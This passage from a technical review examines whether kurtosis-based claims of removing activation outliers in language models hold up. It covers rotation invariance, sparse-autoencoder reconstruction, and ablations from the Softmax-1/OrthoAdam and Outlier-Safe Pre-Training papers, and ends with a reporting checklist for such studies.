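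The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, because one can lower kurtosis by rotating the activations. Rotation changes neither $\gamma$ nor $w_1$. If every token vector $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{x}$, the mean becomes $\mathbf{Q}\boldsymbol{\mu}$, which has the same length. The covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ becomes $\mathbf{Q}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{Q}^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues. These are the variances along the principal components, so PC1's share stays the same, and so does their sum, $\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert^2$. A random rotation would have the following effect on the first two layers in the example:

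| Large channel | Kurtosis before → after | MMR before → after | $\gamma$ | PC1 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,000 | 998 → 3 | 1,480 → 5 | 32 | 0.1% |
| Varies around zero | 998 → 3 | 1,180 → 5 | 0 | 99.9% |

Both layers now look almost free of outliers by kurtosis and MMR. But rotating the weights and bias of any SAE for the original activations gives an SAE for the rotated ones with the same feature activations and the same error, so the rotated layers are exactly as hard to explain as the original ones. The only possible difference is in training, which usually uses Adam. Adam depends on the axes, so it might not find equally good solutions in both cases.

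An intervention could therefore lower kurtosis greatly without reducing the SAE problem. This is an inference from the geometry, not an experimental result, and it may not hold in practice because training a model differently changes more than its coordinates. SOAP may be an example, because He and colleagues found that it combined low kurtosis with very similar token vectors, which suggests that a large shared direction remained.

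### Interventions that remove the dominant direction

An intervention that stops a model from producing massive activations, rather than spreading them over more channels, should lower both kurtosis and PC1's share. Gated attention may be one such intervention. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) compared the output of attention before and after a learned gate in a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the gate, the variance was spread over more directions, and less of it lay in directions that stood out from random noise. They also report that the first token's representation came to dominate during training in models without the gate, but much less so in models with it.

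This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The before-and-after comparison uses one trained model and measures the output of attention, so it doesn't show how PC1's share of the residual stream would differ between a gated and an ungated model. Kim and colleagues also rescaled each channel to the same variance first, which would hide a channel that is large on most tokens.

The kind of gate also affects whether a model has attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb a large share of attention whatever their content. In their work on spikes and sinks, Sun and colleagues found that gates prevent sinks if they respond to the current token and each channel or attention head has its own gate. A fixed gate suppressed neither the sinks nor the massive activations. Knowing only that a model uses gated attention is therefore not enough to predict whether an SAE will have to handle them.

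Delisle and Tan came closest to testing an outlier intervention directly, in the vision model DINOv2. Such models often store information about the whole image in a few background patches, whose activations become huge. Registers are extra tokens that give the model another place to store it. One version of DINOv2 had registers during training. For the others, Delisle and Tan added a register to the finished model and redirected the output of 2 or 50 neurons to it. They trained three SAEs on the patch activations of each version:

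| Version | Largest patch length ÷ median | PC1 share | Total error | Error outside PC1 | All features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Added register, 2 neurons | 19 | 75.7% | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Added register, 50 neurons | 2.3 | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
| Trained with registers | 1.7 | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

The ratio in the table fell sharply, though it compares the lengths of whole patch vectors and so isn't MMR. The total error then rose from 1.3% to over 40%, but most of that rise came from losing a direction that was easy to reconstruct, so total error alone is a misleading measure of how much registers hurt the SAE. Even so, the error outside PC1 rose by about a quarter, and the share of features that recurred across runs fell by almost half.

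The comparison has weaknesses. The error outside PC1 is divided by a different total in each version, because removing the massive activations changes which direction is PC1 and how much variance is left. The fall in sharing also depends on the cutoff of 0.7, and the typical feature's best match in another run improved from a cosine similarity of 0.40 to between 0.47 and 0.48. The sharing rate covers the whole dictionary, but in language models the damage from massive activations was almost entirely in the 50 or so most important features, and this experiment did not rank features by importance.

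## What should a study report before it says that outliers were removed?

Along with a low kurtosis value, a study should report which values the kurtosis was computed from, whether the models being compared were equally well trained, and whether the outcome of interest improved. Two prominent papers that claim to have removed outliers show why these details matter. Both provide more evidence than most, but their headline numbers are easy to misread, and neither fully establishes which of its changes produced the result.

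### Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues report that kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 in a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, and that attention to the first token fell from 65% to 3.3%. They changed both the attention formula and the optimiser.

With standard softmax, a head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something, usually the first token, which is the only one that every later token can see. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator:

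$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The extra 1 in softmax-1's denominator acts like an added token with a score of 0 that contributes nothing to the output. If a head gives 100 tokens a score of −10 each, standard softmax gives each token 1% of the attention, while softmax-1 gives all 100 together less than 0.5%.

OrthoAdam runs Adam in rotated coordinates, using a separate random orthogonal matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ for each set of weights and keeping it fixed during training. At every step, it multiplies the gradient by $\mathbf{Q}$, computes Adam's running averages and update, and multiplies the update by $\mathbf{Q}^\top$ to return to the original coordinates. Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate then no longer favours individual channels. SOAP derives its rotation from the gradients instead.

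The best evidence for separating the effects of the two changes comes from Kaul and colleagues, who trained 130-million-parameter models with neither change, each change alone, or both. "Top-ranked" is how often the first token received more attention than any other token, counting each token and attention head separately.

| Design | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token top-ranked | Perplexity |
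|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | No | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7% | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | No | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4% | 22.7 |
| GPT-2 | No | Yes | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4% | 23.1 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9% | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 | No | No | 435.0 | 170.0 | 10.5% | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | No | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1.6% | 17.2 |
| Llama 2 | No | Yes | 435.8 | 169.5 | 10.3% | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.7% | 17.3 |

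In the GPT-2 design, softmax-1 accounts for nearly all the change in attention, and OrthoAdam accounts for most of the fall in kurtosis on ordinary tokens. The first token's kurtosis becomes low only when both are used.

In the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam alone had no visible effect. Its results were within 2% of the unmodified model's in every column, which is surprisingly close for models trained with different optimisers, so it would be worth repeating the run and checking which optimiser it used.

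The headline figures come from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which Kaul and colleagues trained only with both changes or with neither. Any estimate of each change's separate effect at that size is therefore extrapolated from smaller models.

The recipe also has a third part that the abstract leaves out, a version of RMSNorm with one learned scale for the whole vector. In shorter runs at 130 million parameters, kurtosis was 3.0 with all three parts, but 381 when a standard RMSNorm replaced the single-scale version. That is higher than the 230 that Adam reached with softmax-1 and the standard RMSNorm, so someone who adopted only the two changes named in the abstract might see no benefit.

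### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined three changes in a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- They trained most of the weights with Muon, but kept Adam for the embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector. Using Muon there too would have slowed training by another 6%.
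- They used a single-scale RMSNorm, much like the one in Kaul and colleagues' models.
- They added a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the final prediction. These embedding projections spread any outliers from the Adam-trained embeddings over many channels. After training, one can merge them into the neighbouring weights.

The abstract of Park and colleagues' paper describes a model trained on a trillion tokens and then gives an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. Both figures come from shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, but the paper also plots kurtosis throughout the trillion-token run, where it stayed low.

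The table shows the shorter runs. The last two columns give average accuracy on ten benchmarks, before and after rounding the weights, activations and attention cache to 4 bits.

| Optimiser | Single-scale norm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon for all weights | No | No | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
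| Muon, Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

On its own, switching from Adam to Muon lowered kurtosis by only 13% when Adam still trained the embeddings. Adding the single-scale norm then lowered kurtosis by a factor of 24 and raised 4-bit accuracy by 7.4 points. Adding the embedding projection lowered kurtosis further, from 66.69 to 0.04, but raised 4-bit accuracy by only 1.1 points.

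Park and colleagues did not train an Adam model with the single-scale norm, the embedding projection or both, so their table doesn't establish that Muon is necessary. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that the norm would not be enough with Adam, since their small Adam models still had a kurtosis of 140 with softmax-1 and a single-scale norm. Nobody seems to have tested the projection with Adam.

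Filling in the missing rows by assuming that the effects add up would be risky. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) compared RMSNorm with Derf, a replacement based on the error function. At its default setting, Derf raised the loss by 0.97 with Muon but only about 0.31 with AdamW. Changing one constant from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the increase to about 0.19 with Muon but raised it to about 0.37 with AdamW, so Derf now did less harm with Muon than with AdamW. The experiment measured loss rather than outliers, but there is no obvious reason to expect the effects on outliers to be simpler.

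The two papers' results also differ on attention. Kaul and colleagues needed softmax-1 to get low kurtosis on the first token. Park and colleagues kept standard softmax and found no massive activations, even though their model still directed a lot of attention at the first token. Attention sinks can therefore exist without outliers, at least under Park and colleagues' recipe.

### A checklist

The table lists what a study should report, the mistake each item prevents, and how far the two papers go.

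| What to report | False conclusion it prevents | *From Attention to Activation* | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula and its baseline | Equal values mean equal outliers in any two papers | Yes | Formula, but not which values it covers |
| Every layer and the whole run | Outliers are gone, when they are in another layer or peaked earlier | Layers of finished models | Whole run, with one value for all layers |
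| Results with and without the first token | A change on one token applies to all of them | Yes | No |
| Equal loss and tuned learning rates | The intervention worked, when one model was badly trained | Equal loss, one learning rate | Nearly equal loss, no learning-rate sweep |
| Several random seeds | A lucky run is a real effect | No | No |
| Number of large channels | Outliers disappeared, when they multiplied | Largest value only | Test for extreme values |
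| Random-rotation control | The model's content changed, when only its coordinates did | A related check at one size | For quantisation only |
| The outcome itself | A lower statistic means a better model | Quantisation | Quantisation |

### Which numbers went into the statistic?

Kaul and colleagues calculate centred kurtosis across the channels of each token, which is 3 for Gaussian values. Their result of 3.1 is therefore almost exactly what a model without outliers would give. Subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of 0.1, close to Park and colleagues' 0.04. For channel-RMS kurtosis, which is 1 when all channels are equally large, a value of 3.1 would mean that some channels were clearly larger than others.

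Park and colleagues give the formula for excess kurtosis but don't say whether they compute it for each token or pool values across tokens. Their model has about 2,000 channels, so the 1,819 they report could be a per-token average only if one channel held over 90% of the energy on nearly every token. Kaul and colleagues found a kurtosis of only 352 on ordinary tokens in a model of similar size, so pooling seems more likely.

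Whether an excess kurtosis of 0.04 rules out outliers at the first token depends on how it was computed. If it is a per-token average over sequences of 2,048 tokens, an excess kurtosis of about 80 at the first token would raise it by only about 0.04. If it pools all the values, even a single activation with a value in the thousands would push it far higher. Reporting the first token separately would show whether it has outliers.

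A study should also specify which measure of attention it reports. The fall from 65% to 3.3% is in how often the first token received the most attention, not its share of all attention. In a separate pair of small models, the first token received the most attention 53% of the time and had a 46% share of all attention with standard softmax, compared with 2% and 4% with softmax-1.

Averages over layers can also hide problems in individual layers. Kaul and colleagues plotted first-token kurtosis by layer and found a small rise in the final layers of their two smallest models, even with both changes. Similarly, a final value can miss an earlier peak.

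### Were the models equally well trained?

An untrained network has almost no outliers, so a badly trained one can be mistaken for one whose outliers were successfully removed. Kaul and colleagues trained one model using SGD without momentum. It had a kurtosis of 3.2 but a perplexity of 33.4, compared with 26.6 for a similar model trained with Adam. With momentum, SGD reached a perplexity of 25.3 and a kurtosis of 5.0, after eight times as many steps as Adam. Only the run with momentum is good evidence that a model can perform well without outliers.

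Removing outliers can also lower performance at full precision. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, found this with the modified softmax from *Quantizable Transformers*. After a trillion tokens, Park and colleagues' model scored 44.4 on average at full precision, while their Adam model scored 45.9. At 4 bits, their model scored 35.7 and the Adam model 26.5. Someone who plans to use 4-bit rounding would accept that trade, but someone who wants a cleaner model for interpretability research might not.

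Learning rates are a bigger gap in both papers. Kaul and colleagues used a peak of 0.001 for both Adam and OrthoAdam. Park and colleagues used 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon, and don't describe a search over either. Their Adam rate is five times Kaul and colleagues' at the same model size, although their batches were also much larger, which often justifies a higher rate. Since higher learning rates usually produce more outliers, part of the baseline's kurtosis of 1,819 may come from the learning rate rather than Adam itself.

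Seeds matter less for these headline results, because a fall in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 is far larger than any seed variation in the literature, but they matter a lot for smaller differences. In one of He and colleagues' designs, peak kurtosis varied so much between seeds that a single run could easily make an intervention with no effect appear to halve it.

### How many large channels are left?

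Kurtosis can fall as the number of outliers grows, so a study should also report how many channels are large, using a cutoff relative to the median channel in the same layer. In Kaul and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model with both changes, kurtosis was 3.1, but the largest value on ordinary tokens still averaged 333. Both figures would be expected if all 1,024 channels had a spread of nearly 100. A fixed cutoff of 6 would then count almost every channel as an outlier.

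Park and colleagues looked for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean and found none in their model. This test works well for rare spikes but poorly when many channels are large, because those channels also raise the standard deviation. If more than about one channel in 36 is equally large, none of them can exceed six standard deviations. In the earlier example, where 76 of 768 channels are 20 times as large as the rest, the large channels are only 3.1 standard deviations from zero.

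### Would a rotation have done the same?

A rotation alone can bring a trained Adam model's kurtosis down to about 3, so a fair test of an intervention should compare the new model with a rotated version of the Adam model. Park and colleagues' trillion-token models allow this comparison for 4-bit rounding. The quantisation methods QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the activations first, and SpinQuant also learns which rotation to use.

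| Rounding method | Perplexity, Adam | Perplexity, all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Without rotation, the Adam model's perplexity is about 300 times that of Park and colleagues' model, but with SpinQuant it is only 9% higher. A rotation therefore provides most of the same protection.

A random rotation can't reveal a dominant direction that is already spread over many channels. The embedding projection might leave such a direction, since it is meant to spread outliers out. Kaul and colleagues ran a more thorough check on their 350-million-parameter model. They rotated each layer's output into the coordinates that OrthoAdam uses, in case the outliers had moved there. They also rotated each output to line up with its own singular directions, to gauge how high a rotation could push kurtosis. For interpretability,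 it would be simpler to report the mean-to-spread ratio and PC1's share of the variance, which rotation doesn't change.

### Did the outcome improve?

Both papers measured the effect of quantisation directly, and their results show why kurtosis can't replace this measurement. The table gives the increase in perplexity after rounding Kaul and colleagues' unmodified models. "Separate scales" means 8-bit rounding of weights and activations with one scale per channel. "Shared scales" means 8-bit rounding with one scale per tensor, and it also rounds each layer's outputs. The 4-bit version rounds only the weights.

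| Model | First-token kurtosis | 8-bit, separate scales | 8-bit, shared scales | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 314 | 0.27 | 11.7 | 36.6 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 515 | 0.18 | 23.6 | 657 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 820 | 0.13 | 36.1 | 118,491 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 1,657 | 0.24 | 31.6 | 3,564 |
| Llama 2, 130M | 435 | 0.30 | 26.2 | 4.1 |

With separate scales, 8-bit rounding barely harmed any model, however high its kurtosis. At 4 bits, the Llama 2 model's perplexity rose by 4.1 points, while that of a GPT-2 model with a similar kurtosis rose by 657.

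Park and colleagues' runs include a similar mismatch. Using Muon for every weight, instead of using Adam for the embeddings, cut kurtosis by more than three quarters but also lowered 4-bit accuracy. So lower kurtosis didn't guarantee a more robust model even within a single set of experiments.

Neither paper tested whether its models were easier to interpret. Their results are evidence about quantisation, and showing that sparse autoencoders work better on these models would require a separate experiment.

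### Is this too much to ask?

Researchers can reasonably object that a full set of controls is expensive, since training large models is already the most expensive part of a study and the controls repeat it with several seeds and learning rates. Xu notes that controlled comparisons of optimisers often use smaller models for this reason.

But most of the checklist needs no extra training. Stating the formula takes no computation. Separating the first token, counting large channels and applying a rotation all use activations the researchers have already collected. Measuring every layer during training requires only a few extra passes over a small sample of text at each checkpoint.

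Even the missing ablations can be practical to run. At the speed Park and colleagues report for Adam, about 4 million tokens per second, a 100-billion-token run takes about 7 hours on their hardware. The three missing Adam runs would have taken about 20 hours in total, compared with 68 hours for the trillion-token Adam baseline.

Researchers can also do the compute-heavy checks on smaller models. *Muown* (2026), which proposes a variant of Muon, tested eight learning rates at 124 million parameters and used several seeds at 500 million, but only one seed at 1 billion and 2.7 billion. The smaller runs show how much results vary with the learning rate and the seed, although that variation may change with scale.

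If a study reports only four items, the best choices are probably the exact formula with its baseline, separate results for the first token, a comparison at equal loss with tuned learning rates, and a direct measurement of the outcome. The formula and the first-token results prevent most misreadings of the metric. Equal loss and tuned learning rates help prevent a poorly trained baseline model from making the method look better than it is. The direct measurement matters most, because a study that shows a real improvement in quantisation or interpretability is useful even if its kurtosis values are misleading. Only tuning the learning rates requires more training runs.
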